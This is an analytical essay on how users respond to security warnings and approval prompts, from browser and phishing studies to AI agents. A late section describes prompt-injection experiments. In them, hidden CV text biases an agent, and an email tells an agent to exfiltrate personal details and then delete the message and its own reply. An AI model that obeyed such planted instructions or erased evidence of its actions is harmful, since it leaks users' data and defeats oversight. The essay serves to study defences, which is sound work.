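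His calculation also leaves out some of the harm to other people. It includes money that banks lose, but not the cost of dealing with worried customers, which he showed could be just as large. If a tenth of Wells Fargo's 48 million customers needed help resetting a password, at $10 each, the bank would spend $48 million. Attackers can also use one person's account to deceive that person's friends. Some people were already taking precautions when the losses he counted occurred, so the losses might have been higher if nobody had.

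Harm to third parties matters more when an agent has access to a mailbox. If Dana's agent leaks her clients' documents, the clients suffer most of the damage. She could reasonably decide that a precaution isn't worth her time, even though her clients would reasonably want her to take it. Better information about her own risk won't resolve this conflict, because she may already understand that risk correctly. A rule from her employer or an agent with safer default settings might resolve it.

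### Effort as a limited budget

Users may agree to a single request that takes a few seconds, but requests rarely come one at a time. In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees at two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security rules. The employees weighed what they saw as the personal drawbacks and benefits of complying. Beautement and colleagues concluded that people comply up to a certain point, after which compliance falls, and that organisations should use this limited willingness where it matters most.

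Angela Sasse, one of the three researchers, set out the idea in a later talk, *Designing for the Human Element in Security*. She says that the burden people perceive influences them more than the burden a researcher could measure, and that it builds up from task to task. It includes mental effort, delay and having to restart work after an interruption. Her examples include spending 30 minutes a day logging in and two hours a month updating passwords. Some employees get around the rules, for example by using a gadget that moves the mouse so that the screen never locks. Others give up something useful, such as answering work email from home.

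*Comply or die is dead* reports a similar finding from a larger set of interviews, with 126 employees. One reason staff gave for breaking security policies was that security conflicted with getting their work done.

If the theory is right, people's response to a request should depend on how many other requests they have already dealt with. Interviews are a poor way to test this, because an employee who skips the tenth task of the day after running out of patience may give the same explanation as one who would have skipped it at nine in the morning. The 17 interviews also didn't measure the size of anyone's budget, so "budget" is more a useful comparison than a quantity. Someone using an agent at home has no manager who can discipline them, so they might give up on precautions sooner than an employee would.

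The theory implies that agent designers do harm by adding unnecessary approval prompts, even if each takes only a moment. When Dana approves a change to her calendar, she uses some of the effort she could have put into checking a payment. Habituation would also make her less careful, but for a different reason, because the prompts all look alike. A new design might win back her attention without making her any more willing to check each request.

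### Fear and a usable remedy

The psychologist Ronald Rogers developed protection motivation theory in the 1970s from research on frightening messages, and researchers have applied it mostly to health. It divides the decision to protect oneself into two judgements. People assess the threat by asking how bad it would be and how likely it is to happen to them. They assess their ability to cope by asking whether the recommended action works (response efficacy), whether they can carry it out (self-efficacy) and how much trouble it is (response cost). The version in *When information security depends on font size* also includes the rewards of carrying on as before, which can be considerable for the user of an agent.

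Dana might accept that her mailbox is a plausible target and still do nothing, because she doubts that reading the prompt would reveal an attack. According to the theory, a warning should therefore both describe the danger and give her an action she can manage and believes will work.

A security message can describe a harm (a threat appeal), explain what to do about it (a coping appeal), or do both. *Using protection motivation theory in the design of nudges* (Van Bavel, Rodríguez-Priego and colleagues, 2019) tested these appeals in an online experiment with 2,024 internet users in Germany, Sweden, Poland, Spain and the UK. Both appeals made behaviour more secure, but the coping appeal had a significantly larger effect. It worked as well alone as it did combined with the threat appeal.

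*Nudging Users to Change Breached Passwords Using the Protection Motivation Theory* (Zou, Le and colleagues, 2024) describes a test with real accounts that had less impressive results. In the summer of 2022, the researchers looked up participants' email addresses in Have I Been Pwned, a database of stolen login details. They told each of 1,386 people about a breach that had exposed one of their passwords and recommended changing it. Some participants also saw a threat appeal, a coping appeal or both. A follow-up survey asked participants whether they had changed the password.

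| Message | Intended to change the password | Later said they had changed it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recommendation only | 58.2% | 22.7% |
| With threat appeal | 67.3% | 28.0% |
| With coping appeal | 62.9% | 27.3% |
| With both | 62.3% | 31.1% |

The threat appeal alone led the most people to say they intended to change the password, but its effect on reported behaviour was small enough that it could be due to chance. Only people who saw both appeals were significantly more likely than the control group to say that they had changed it. If that effect is real, it amounts to one extra reported change for every 12 people who saw both. But it may also be due to chance, because the overall comparison of the four groups found no significant difference, and Zou and colleagues made six separate comparisons with the control group, which made a false positive more likely.

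The gap between intention and action is much clearer. Across all groups, 63% of participants meant to change the password, but only 27% of those who answered the follow-up said they had. The first survey alone would have made the warning seem more than twice as effective as it was. Even the lower figure is self-reported.

The coping appeal didn't make participants more confident that they could change the password, so this was an imperfect test of the theory. Some couldn't find an account to change, and others asked for a reset email that never came. Herley's argument also fits these results. The breaches were five years old on average, and 74% of those who reported having an account said it was unimportant to them, so following the advice may not have been worth their time.

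Fear does sometimes persuade people to act more safely. *Framing Effects on Online Security Behavior* (Rodríguez-Priego, van Bavel and colleagues, 2020) reports a laboratory experiment in which a warning about what participants could lose led to safer behaviour. The safe choices, such as picking a secure connection or logging out, were part of the task and easy to make. This is consistent with protection motivation theory, since people who already have an easy way to protect themselves may need only a reason to use it.

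Many people are worried but don't feel able to protect themselves. In *Insights From Panel Data*, which surveyed 928 people twice about online privacy, respondents saw the collection and sharing of their data as a severe problem that affected them personally. They had some faith in particular protective measures but little in their own ability to protect themselves, and they did so only rarely or occasionally. Alarming them further would probably not have helped much. However, the survey doesn't establish that low confidence caused the inaction, since some respondents may have lacked confidence because they had never tried.

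Better instructions may also have only a brief effect. *Response efficacy messages produce stronger passwords* (2025) experimentally compared messages about whether strong passwords work with messages about people's ability to create them. Neither kind had a clear effect on behaviour after four weeks.

### Too much advice

Even a user with plenty of time and confidence would struggle to decide where to start. For *A Comprehensive Quality Evaluation of Security and Privacy Advice on the Web* (2020), Redmiles, Warford and colleagues collected pages that people find when they search for security advice and pages that security experts and librarians recommend. They identified 374 different pieces of advice. Spending just one minute a year on each would take more than six hours.

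The researchers then asked 1,586 members of the public how easy the advice would be to follow, and 41 security professionals whether it would work. The public gave only 49 of the 374 pieces of advice the worst possible rating for confidence, time, disruption or difficulty, and the professionals considered 89% of the 374 effective.

Neither professionals nor users could narrow down the list of advice. The professionals placed 118 pieces of advice among the top five things a user should do, and users placed 146 among their top three. The two groups' priorities had little or no relation to each other. The US government alone offered 205 pieces of advice. Redmiles and colleagues call this a crisis of prioritisation and suggest putting a single central authority in charge of official advice.

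The figure of 118 somewhat exaggerates the disagreement. Each professional rated an average of 38 pieces of advice without seeing the whole list, and they might have been stricter if they had compared everything. "Effective" also means only that the professionals thought the advice worked. They rated keeping a password until it is compromised as harmful, although that was by then the official US guidance.

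Experts disagree even when asked for a short list. In 2014, researchers at Google asked 231 security experts for the three tips they would give to a person who isn't good with technology, and received 152 different answers. The most common, keeping software up to date, came from only 90 experts. Five recommended writing passwords down, which others advised against. Some answers differed only in wording, as when one expert said to be suspicious in general and another said to be suspicious of links in emails, but a user who hears both still has to work out what to do.

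The advice can also be hard to read. Redmiles and colleagues tested documents by removing words and asking people to fill them in. Pages from Google, Apple and Facebook scored 45%, 42% and 38% on average, below the 50% that indicates partial comprehension. Pages from security firms scored higher, perhaps because many of their customers have little technical knowledge. The clearest explanation of a danger may therefore come from a company that sells protection against it.

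### Why awareness campaigns fail

Governments and companies often respond to risky behaviour with an awareness campaign. *Cyber Security Awareness Campaigns* (Bada, Sasse and Nurse, 2019) reviews research on why these campaigns so often fail to change what people do. It argues mainly that many people can already answer questions about security correctly but don't act on what they know. A campaign has to convince people that the information is relevant to them, show them how to respond and make them willing to do so despite everything else they have to do.

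Security campaigns often use fear, which Bada and colleagues consider a poor technique. Stress can lead people to deny that they have any security decision to make, and a photograph of a sinister hacker may seem funny or irrelevant to them. The review also criticises campaigns for being too general, making unrealistic assumptions about what motivates people and failing to measure whether behaviour changed. It recommends a few simple, consistent rules, followed by training and feedback while people form the new habit.

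Bada and colleagues' most serious criticism is that official sites, by repeatedly telling people to do things like use strong passwords, shift onto users problems that service providers and product makers should solve. The British campaign Cyber Streetwise told the public that the weakest links in security "are you and me". Most of the official campaign sites in Britain and Africa also lacked a telephone helpline.

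The review is better at explaining how campaigns might fail than at showing which ones did. It describes two campaigns in Britain and two in Africa mainly by their slogans and contents, and gives no figures on results. It also rejects fear too sweepingly, since threats had some effect in the experiments, particularly alongside a remedy.

### A worked example: 40 approval prompts a day

The argument about users' time also applies to approval prompts. In a made-up example, Dana's agent asks for her approval 40 times a day, and she spends five seconds on each prompt.

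1. Forty prompts at five seconds each take 200 seconds a day.
2. Over 250 working days, that comes to 50,000 seconds, or 13.9 hours.
3. If Dana values her time at $20 an hour, the prompts cost her $278 a year.
4. Without them, she would have a 1% chance each year of losing $2,000, which is an average loss of $20.
5. She spots the harmful request 14% of the time, so the prompts save her 14% of $20, or $2.80.

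The prompts cost Dana about 100 times what they save. Paying closer attention would not help enough, because catching every attack would save her only $20. The 10,000 prompts save her $2.80 in total, so to be worth her time, each could take no more than a twentieth of a second.

If the agent asks only before it makes a payment, which happens 100 times a year, the prompts take 500 seconds and cost $2.78, so they are barely worth having. This assumes that she would lose the $2,000 through a payment, since these prompts would not stop the agent from emailing her bank statements to a stranger.

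The result depends heavily on the size of the loss and how often Dana catches it. The table shows what the prompts save in a year, again assuming a 1% chance of a loss.

| Possible loss | Catches 14% | Catches 50% | Catches 90% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $2,000 | $2.80 | $10 | $18 |
| $20,000 | $28 | $100 | $180 |
| $200,000 | $280 | $1,000 | $1,800 |

Forty prompts a day cost $278 a year. They save more than that only in the bottom row, and only barely at a 14% catch rate. A hundred prompts a year save more than they cost throughout the table, provided they cover the action that causes the loss. Dana might also catch a larger share of harmful payments, since she would have more patience for each prompt. If she spent 15 seconds on each instead of five and caught half the harmful payments, the prompts would cost $8.33 a year and save $10 even in the top row.

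The table can also account for harm to other people. If a leak would cost Dana $2,000 and her clients another $18,000, the prompts would save $28 in total, but only $2.80 of that would go to Dana.

The 1% chance of a loss is the least certain figure. OpenAI had not seen large-scale attacks by late 2025, but agents such as Muse have since reached the general public, and an agent can overreach without an attacker. If the chance were 5%, every figure in the table would be five times as large, and 40 prompts a day would still not be worth it to avoid a $2,000 loss.

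### Applying this to common advice about agents

Advice about agents mostly comes down to limiting what the agent can reach, watching it work and reviewing each action before it happens.

| Advice | What it asks of the user | What it can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Limit access | A few minutes once, plus the loss of whatever the agent would have done with that access | Any harm that requires the missing permission |
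| Watch it work | Attention for as long as the agent is running | Mistakes that are visible on the screen |
| Review each action | A few seconds, many times a day | Harmful actions that the prompt describes clearly enough to recognise |

Limiting access is cheapest when the user doesn't need the permission. Suppose Dana takes ten minutes to disconnect an old account that she never asks the agent to use. That costs her $3.33 once, requires no more patience afterward and protects her even when she isn't paying attention. It also does well under protection motivation theory, because users can easily see why an agent can't leak files it can't open. She only needs to find the right setting, which a warning could link to directly.

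Removing a permission that Dana does use can cost her more than it saves. If she stopped the agent from sending email, she would have to check and send nine replies a day herself. At ten seconds each, that would take 6.25 hours a year and cost her $125, compared with an average loss of $20. She could reasonably keep the permission, unless the mailbox held something much more valuable or her clients' documents were also at risk. General advice to "limit access" doesn't distinguish between permissions people use and those they don't, though the user's decision depends on it.

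Watching the agent takes up much of the time it was supposed to save. If the agent spends ten minutes a month on a bank's website, watching it takes two hours a year, worth $40. That could be worthwhile for someone with large savings, since a wrong payee or amount would show on the screen. It makes little sense when the agent is sorting a mailbox, because Dana would have to read every message to notice the hidden instruction. And she can't watch an assistant such as Muse that keeps working after she has closed the app.

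Reviewing every action takes the most effort in the worked example, and it tries the user's patience all day. Dana may reasonably doubt that it works, because her prompt never showed her the hidden text. A prompt that read "This reply sends two bank statements to someone you have never emailed" would describe a specific danger that she could judge for herself, and a button would let her refuse. Making the prompt more frightening would not solve the problem.

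Agent companies can spare users some of this effort by choosing safer settings before release. If a million users each spent ten minutes finding and turning off a permission they didn't need, the lost time would be worth about $3.3 million at $20 an hour. If the permission were off by default, only the people who wanted it would have to change the setting.

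## What experiments on browser warnings and phishing training found

Web browsers have warned people about dangerous sites for about 20 years, so researchers can watch how people respond instead of asking what they would do. Early laboratory studies suggested that most people ignore the warnings. Later records from people's own computers showed that users followed some warnings nine times out of ten and others less than a third of the time.

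### Active and passive phishing warnings

For *You've Been Warned*, Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008) recruited 60 people in Pittsburgh for what they described as a study of online shopping. Participants bought cheap items from Amazon and eBay with their own credit cards. After each purchase, they checked their email, where the researchers had sent a fake message threatening to cancel the order unless they followed a link. The link led to a copy of the shop's login page, and 58 of the 60 participants clicked at least one such link.

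One group saw Firefox's active warning and another saw Internet Explorer's. Both warnings blocked the fake page until the user chose to leave or continue. A third group saw Internet Explorer's passive warning, a small box that the user could only dismiss. A fourth group saw no warning.

| Warning | People | Clicked a link | Entered login details |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Firefox, active | 20 | 20 | 0 |
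| Internet Explorer, active | 20 | 19 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer, passive | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| None | 10 | 9 | 9 |

The passive warning did no better than no warning. Of the 39 people who saw an active warning, 30 (77%) entered nothing. (The paper gives 79%, apparently because it also counts the one person who heeded the passive warning.)

The two kinds of warning differed in more than whether they interrupted the user. The passive warning could take five seconds to appear, and anyone typing at that moment dismissed it by accident. Six of the ten people missed it at least once, and two never saw it. It also gave no advice, so a quicker and clearer passive warning might have helped some of them.

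The two active warnings also had very different results. Internet Explorer's phishing warning looked much like its warning for routine certificate errors, and ten people who saw it said they had seen it before, compared with four for Firefox's warning. People who recognised a warning were more likely to ignore it. "Oh, I always ignore those," one explained. Egelman and colleagues therefore recommend that serious warnings look different from minor ones. But participants kept the browser they already used, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

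Some people stayed safe without understanding why. Seven Firefox users left the fake site without reading the whole warning. Two Internet Explorer users closed the window and clicked the link again four or five times, believing the site was broken. Closing the window kept them off the fake site, an outcome the researchers call failing safely. About a third of those who heeded a warning still thought the email was genuine and that they had lost their order.

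### Certificate warnings in the laboratory

A website proves its identity to a browser with a digital certificate. If the browser can't verify the certificate, an attacker may be intercepting the connection, or the site's owner may have made a mistake. The browser usually can't distinguish the two, so it shows a warning that the user can override.

Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues (2009) first surveyed 409 people for *Crying Wolf*, and fewer than half said they would continue past a certificate warning. The researchers then asked 100 people to look up information on their bank's website and a university library's, and showed them certificate warnings as they did so. The table gives the share who continued.

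| Browser | Bank | Library |
|---|---:|---:|
| Firefox 2 | 90% | 95% |
| Firefox 3 | 55% | 60% |
| Internet Explorer 7 | 90% | 100% |

People were far less cautious than the survey answers suggested. They were only slightly more careful on the bank's website, where an attack would do more damage. Firefox 3 required several steps to get past the warning, and some participants found this so complicated that they asked to switch browsers. Its figure is therefore lower partly because some people wanted to continue but couldn't work out how.

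Cranor, who worked on both experiments, told SC Magazine that "people don't read warnings and don't understand them when they do read them."

### Repeated warnings

Habituation can spread from one warning to another. Egelman and colleagues describe an experiment with Windows messages in which people who had seen a message several times began to dismiss it without reading it, and did the same with a similar message in a different situation. They paid attention again only when a message looked more urgent.

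Brain scans suggest that the decline starts almost immediately. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Vance and colleagues reported that activity in visual areas fell sharply the second time people saw a warning, but fell less when the warning kept changing appearance. A scan can't show whether someone will make a worse decision, so a follow-up, *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), combined five days of scans with a three-week experiment on people's own phones. In the scans, attention fell during each day and only partly recovered by the next. People also heeded permission warnings on their phones less and less over the three weeks, but the decline was slower for those whose warnings changed appearance.

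Changing a warning's appearance draws attention to the warning as a whole, but not necessarily to its most important words. To address this, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues added small obstacles to the box that appears before someone installs software (*Your Attention Please*, 2013). Some versions required users to interact with the key text before they could continue. In one test, the researchers first got people used to a box in which that text was irrelevant, then put critical information there. People who had to interact with the text were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as those who saw an ordinary box.

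### Millions of real warnings

Laboratory participants know they are being watched. Akhawe and Felt (2013) avoided this problem in *Alice in Warningland* by recording responses to 25.4 million Firefox and Chrome warnings during ordinary browsing. The data came from users who shared usage statistics with the browser makers. The table shows how often people clicked through a warning to reach the site.

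| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---:|---:|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

For five of these six warnings, most people who saw the warning heeded it, and Akhawe and Felt concluded that security warnings can work. The exception was Chrome's certificate warning, which made up two-thirds of the 25.4 million warnings they recorded, so people clicked through roughly half of all the warnings.

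Felt worked for Google, which makes Chrome, and Akhawe built the Firefox measurements as an intern at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, so both had some interest in showing that browser warnings work. However, the worst result was Chrome's, and they called it undesirable in the paper.

Accuracy probably explains much of the difference between types of warning. Both browsers based their phishing and malware warnings on a Google list of dangerous sites that was almost always right. A certificate warning was much more likely to be a false alarm, so someone who ignored it may have judged correctly. Akhawe and Felt suspect that people also doubted accurate warnings about sites they trusted. Chrome showed a full malware warning when a well-known site loaded content, such as an advertisement, from a dangerous one, and the click-through rate for its malware warnings varied from 11% to 25% depending on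 the week. Firefox silently blocked such content, and its rate hardly changed.

The gap between the two browsers' click-through rates for certificate warnings comes partly from how they were counted. By default, Firefox saved a user's decision to accept a site's certificate, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Suppose someone leaves one faulty site and visits another nine times. Firefox would record two warnings and one click-through, or 50%. Chrome would record ten warnings and nine click-throughs, or 90%, for the same behavior. Chrome also did not let users bypass the warning on some important sites, such as PayPal, and the study excluded those cases. Akhawe and Felt estimated that this could account for up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

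They also found signs of habituation. The most common certificate error in Chrome made up 56% of these warnings, and people clicked through it 82% of the time. Expired certificates made up 18%, and people clicked through those warnings 57% of the time. People also clicked through the most common error faster. Repetition may not be the only reason, because a warning about an expired certificate often appears on a site that worked the day before, which makes it more surprising.

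People clicked Chrome's "Help me understand" button in only 1.6% of certificate warnings, so anything they needed to know had to be in the main text. Technical skill didn't make people more likely to heed warnings. Linux users, who tend to be more technical, clicked through Firefox's phishing warning 35% of the time, compared with 9% for Windows users. The Linux users may have felt more confident that they could handle the risk, though Linux gives no extra protection against phishing.

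### Chrome's redesigned certificate warning

Google then tried to improve its worst warning. *Improving SSL Warnings*, by Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, describes new wording that replaced technical terms with the heading "Your connection is not private" and a short statement that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords or credit card details. The new design made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the link to the site behind the word "Advanced".

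In summer 2014, the researchers randomly gave different versions to users of Chrome's test releases. Each version appeared more than 4,000 times.

| Wording | Design | Adherence |
|---|---|---:|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new wording alone raised adherence by only 1.2 points. Adding the new design with a grey background raised it by another 26.2 points. When Google released that version to everyone, adherence rose from 37% to 62% and was still 61% several months later, so novelty doesn't explain the improvement.

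Felt and colleagues also tried to make the warning easier to understand, but mostly failed. They collected 7,537 answers to short surveys about the old and new wording and the warnings in other browsers. One question asked what might happen to someone who ignored the warning while checking email, and offered two answers: a hacker might read the email, or the computer might get malicious software. With the new wording, 49% correctly chose the hacker, up from 38% with the old, but random guessing would have scored 50%. Another question asked people to choose from a list what a hacker might see if they ignored a warning on a bank's website. Only 18% chose bank statements alone, the same share as with the old wording. Most thought everything on the list was at risk, including documents on their own computer.

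A warning can therefore change what people do without teaching them anything. This is useful when the recommended choice is right, but nobody knows how many of these warnings signalled real attacks. Some of the people who turned back probably gave up on a harmless site. A company could just as easily use a bright button to lead people towards a risky choice that benefits the company.

Felt and colleagues worried that some users might miss the hidden link or switch to another browser. They found no complaints in Chrome's help centre from people who couldn't find the link, but someone who had switched browsers would have had little reason to complain there.

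### Android permissions

Unlike certificate warnings, which signal a possible problem, permission screens appear even when everything is normal. In 2011, Android phones listed everything an app could access on the last page before installation, and users had to accept the whole list or cancel. Later versions of Android ask for sensitive permissions while the app is running. Users who connect an agent to a mailbox similarly decide what a program may do in future.

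In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. The observations gave almost the same result. Of the 24 people the researchers could assess, four looked at the list of permissions, ten knew about it but didn't look, and ten had never noticed it. Three of those who knew about the list but didn't look said they used to.

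Few people understood the list. Each survey respondent answered three multiple-choice questions about what a permission allowed, and eight of 302 (3%) answered all three correctly. The marking was strict, since respondents had to select every correct option and no incorrect ones. Just over half of the answers included at least one correct option. But people also struggled when they discussed an app they used. Only nine of 25 correctly said whether it could send text messages without their knowledge, and three of the four people whose app had this permission said it couldn't.

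The layout caused some of the confusion. Narrower permissions were listed in small print under large headings such as "Phone calls", and many people read only the headings. One permission under that heading let an app read the phone's number and see whether a call was in progress, but several participants thought it let the app listen to their calls. If every app seems to ask for alarming permissions, users have little reason to study any one list. Felt and colleagues recommend describing risks instead of technical resources, and leaving out permissions that could do little harm.

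Survey answers about past behaviour again made people seem more careful than interviews did. In the survey, 57% said they had cancelled an installation because of permissions, but only five of the 25 people interviewed could describe doing so when the researchers asked for details. Only two of the 25 had noticed permissions, understood them reasonably well and acted on them.

Even so, a few attentive users might protect others. Six of the 25 participants had learned about permissions from reviews or news articles, and one avoided apps that reviewers accused of draining the battery, although he never read the permission list himself. Security advice spreads in a similar way through relatives who work in computing, but this works only if the experts can see what an app does.

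### Phishing training

Training is meant to prepare people before they need a warning. Many employers use the method that Wash and Cooper tested, in which staff who click a link in a fake phishing email see a lesson. The largest recent trial with a proper control group took place at UC San Diego Health, a medical centre in California. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analysed eight monthly fake phishing emails sent to 19,789 employees in 2023. The medical centre had randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of training or to a control group, whose members saw only an error page if they clicked.

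The training reduced the click rate by an average of 1.7 percentage points. This effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but the choice of email had a much larger effect. About 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, compared with 31% for one about a supposed change to the vacation policy. By the eighth month, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

The difference was only 1.7 points partly because people saw a lesson only after making a mistake, so many employees in the training groups had received no training when the next email arrived. That figure therefore measures the effect of the whole programme, and reading a lesson might help an individual more. But between 37% and 51% of visits to the lessons ended immediately, depending on the version, and employees completed the training only 24% of the time.

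People who completed an interactive lesson that asked them questions had 19% lower odds of clicking a later phishing link than those who received one but didn't finish. Ho and colleagues think the lesson itself may have helped, because people who finished an ordinary page of advice showed no such improvement. This reasoning holds only if the same sort of person finishes both. Answering every question takes more effort than scrolling to a button, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

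The centre also required annual security training. Employees who had just completed it clicked about as often as those who had done it many months before. This comparison wasn't randomised, and nearly everyone had taken the course at some point, so it can't show how often employees would click without the training. It suggests that the training either had little benefit or had one that didn't fade noticeably over the year.

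Other trials had similar results. Ho and colleagues cite a 15-month study of 14,000 employees by Lain and colleagues, in which trained staff did worse than untrained staff, and a smaller randomised trial by Caputo and colleagues that found no significant difference. In a later study by Lain's group, training helped slightly, but no more than emails warning people of consequences if they failed again. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from the reminder that training provides.

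Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Does Phishing Training Work?*, described another comparison of training methods, at a US financial technology firm. Their expanded version, *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, covered 12,511 people and found no significant effect on clicking or reporting. Wash and Cooper's more encouraging results came from a single lesson and only six weeks of follow-up.

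These results show that a page people can close in a second achieves little, not that people can't learn to recognise phishing. According to HR Dive, the San Diego researchers suggested putting more effort into technical protection, including two-factor authentication and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct site.

### Why laboratory and field results differ

Participants in a laboratory expect the researchers to keep them safe, and they want to finish the task they came to do. Akhawe and Felt report that when another team repeated the certificate experiment of Sunshine and colleagues, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to continue. In an earlier study with 57 people, 53% logged in to a bank site despite a warning, but among those who used their own accounts instead of playing a role, only 36% did.

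Participants' wish to cooperate can make an experiment underestimate how many people heed a warning, because the warning interrupts the task they were assigned. When a lesson is itself the assigned task, the same wish can make the experiment overestimate how much people learn. Volunteers in one laboratory study spent 15 minutes on phishing training, whereas most San Diego employees spent less than a minute.

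Laboratory and field studies also differ in how they handle false alarms. People who have seen dozens of harmless certificate errors at home bring that experience to the laboratory, where researchers may treat every click through a warning as a mistake. Felt's slides, *Improving SSL warnings*, list causes of these errors other than an attack, including a wrong computer clock, antivirus software and public Wi-Fi login pages. Field records contain all these cases, but researchers can't use them to tell sensible decisions to continue from dangerous ones.

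In both settings, people's responses depend on the default and on how easily they can leave. Chrome users were more likely to turn back once the safe choice was the obvious one. Firefox remembered exceptions, which changed how often people saw a warning. A person who closes a fake eBay page can still visit the real one, but a certificate error may block the only page that has the information they need. This may be another reason why people heed phishing warnings more often than certificate warnings.

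### What carries over to agents

The browser experiments suggest that an agent's approval prompt should look different from routine messages, recommend a choice and describe the specific danger in its main text. If the user closes or ignores the prompt, the agent should do nothing.

Makers of agents often can't be sure which choice to recommend. When a site is on a browser's list of known fakes, the user should almost certainly leave. Agent makers have no such list for emails that contain hidden instructions, and if they knew an action was harmful, their software could simply block it. Prompts therefore tend to cover the uncertain cases, which makes them more like certificate warnings than phishing warnings.

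Even an accurate detector would produce mostly false alarms if attacks were rare. In an invented example, Dana's agent reads 100 messages a day, and one message in 10,000 contains an attack. The detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. Over 100 days, Dana would probably see one genuine alert and about 100 false ones, which would give her a lot of practice at dismissing alerts.

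Warning frequency also limits how far the Chrome result applies to agents. Adherence stayed above 60% when most Chrome users saw no more than one certificate warning a month, but an agent may ask for approval dozens of times a day. Changing the appearance of the prompts might slow habituation, but users could find the constant changes tiresome, and they still wouldn't know which requests deserved their attention.

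The Android findings apply most directly to setup. Someone who connects an agent to a mailbox sees a list of permissions when they are most eager to use the product, and may accept it without reading. Permissions for agents are also harder to judge than permissions for apps. An app that can send text messages follows its own code, while an agent with access to email may follow instructions from anyone who writes to its user. A permission labeled "Can send email" describes the resource correctly but leaves out that risk.

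Phishing training carries over less well, because it teaches people to examine messages that an agent's user may never open. The problem of reaching people after a mistake does carry over. If the agent has already sent Dana's bank statements to a stranger, a warning can only prompt her to limit the damage, for instance by calling her bank, whereas a browser warning can let her turn back. The San Diego employees mostly closed the page explaining their mistake, and most of the people Zou and colleagues told about a breached password did not report changing it. A real loss of money might hold people's attention for longer, but neither study tested that.

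## Experiments on warnings about AI agents

Since 2025, researchers have tested warnings about AI directly, so the evidence no longer has to come from warnings on browsers and phones. Most of these experiments are small, and several concern chatbots that give advice rather than agents. The largest experiment on agents tested whether a warning helps people notice that an attacker has taken over their agent.

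### Three warnings about a hijacked agent

For *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) built a simulated workplace called HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory). They recruited 303 people online and gave each three of its nine tasks, such as choosing between job applicants or answering email. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o helped with the work. Every task contained an attack. In the hiring task, hidden text in a CV made the agent favour one candidate. In the email task, a message contained instructions for the agent to collect personal details from the inbox, send them to the attacker, and then delete both the message and the reply.

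Each participant saw one of three warnings. The first was a disclaimer that appeared once, at the start. The second was a small reminder beside each of the agent's responses. The third was an alert that interrupted the task when the agent produced something suspicious, and participants had to acknowledge it before continuing.

After each task, participants said whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable". They had in 8.6% of cases with the disclaimer, 20.0% with the reminder and 25.0% with the alert. They described the attack correctly in only 2.7% of cases with the disclaimer and 17.2% with the alert. The disclaimer mostly failed at the attention stage of the C-HIP model, since only 24% of the people who received it recalled seeing it.

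### Where interrupting people helped

The alert worked much better in some tasks than in others. The table shows how often participants noticed something odd in four of them.

| Task | What the attack did | Disclaimer | Alert |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Web search | Made the agent invent its citations | 9.8% | 50% |
| Cover letter | Changed "University" to "Universität" | 6.3% | 40% |
| Choosing a taxi | Added $10 to one company's price | 7.9% | 15% |
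| Email | Leaked personal details and deleted the evidence | 9.3% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how much effort checking took. When an alert interrupted a web search, a participant could click on a citation and find that it led nowhere, and the odd spelling in the cover letter was visible on the screen. To spot the inflated taxi fare, a participant would have had to look up the price somewhere else.

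Effort doesn't fully explain the email result, because the agent had deleted the attacker's message and its own reply. Even a careful person who searched the mailbox might have found nothing. With an alert, Dana would know when to look, but that can't help much if the evidence is gone. She would need a record of the agent's actions that the agent cannot edit.

The figures for each task come from few people. The results tables indicate that the alert group contained 60 people. If so, about 20 of them did each task, so 15% is three people and 50% is ten. The gains for web search and cover letters are large enough to take seriously, but the small gains for taxis and email could easily be due to chance.

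### Weaknesses in the comparison

Every group received a warning, and the disclaimer group served as the baseline, so the experiment can't show whether the disclaimer had any effect.

The paper also gives two sets of group sizes. Its methods section describes random assignment to balanced groups of 101, 103 and 99, but its results tables list 183, 60 and 60. The percentages fit the second set if each person's three tasks are counted separately: 47 of 549 tasks is 8.6%, 36 of 180 is 20.0% and 45 of 180 is 25.0%. With groups of 103 and 99, no whole number of people or tasks gives 20.0% or 25.0%. But a random split into three equal groups would practically never produce 183, 60 and 60. Li and colleagues may have planned unequal groups, or they may have added people to the disclaimer group later. If they added people later, the groups could have differed in more than the warning they saw.

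A bigger problem is that every task contained an attack, so nobody measured false alarms. Participants who answered "unsure" also counted as having noticed something, so a person who was unsure about everything would have had a perfect score. Some people may have said "yes" because the alert about suspicious output was itself something unusual to report, not because they found anything. The rise in correct descriptions is better evidence that the alert helped, since a vague suspicion did not count as a correct description.

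The questionnaire after each task may have made participants more suspicious. In it, they read a description of the attack and said how serious they thought such a problem would be in real life, so they began their second task knowing that someone had manipulated the agent in the first. Ordinary users get no such hint, so they might notice even less.

The order of the questions also undermines the paper's conclusion that people recognise risky tasks but act no more safely in them. Participants rated an attack on a medical report the most serious, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed it only 7.3% of the time. They gave the rating after reading what the attacker had done, so they may not have thought the task was risky while they were doing it.

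Li and colleagues also report an "expert's paradox", in which people with technical expertise do worse than others. In the disclaimer group, experts noticed something in 6.8% of their tasks (14 of 207) and everyone else in 9.6%. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, since the experts would have matched the others by noticing something in only six more tasks. A difference by education is harder to dismiss, because people with a master's degree or doctorate noticed 4.6% of attacks and people with less education noticed 10.7%. However, an advanced degree in another field doesn't make someone an expert on computer security.

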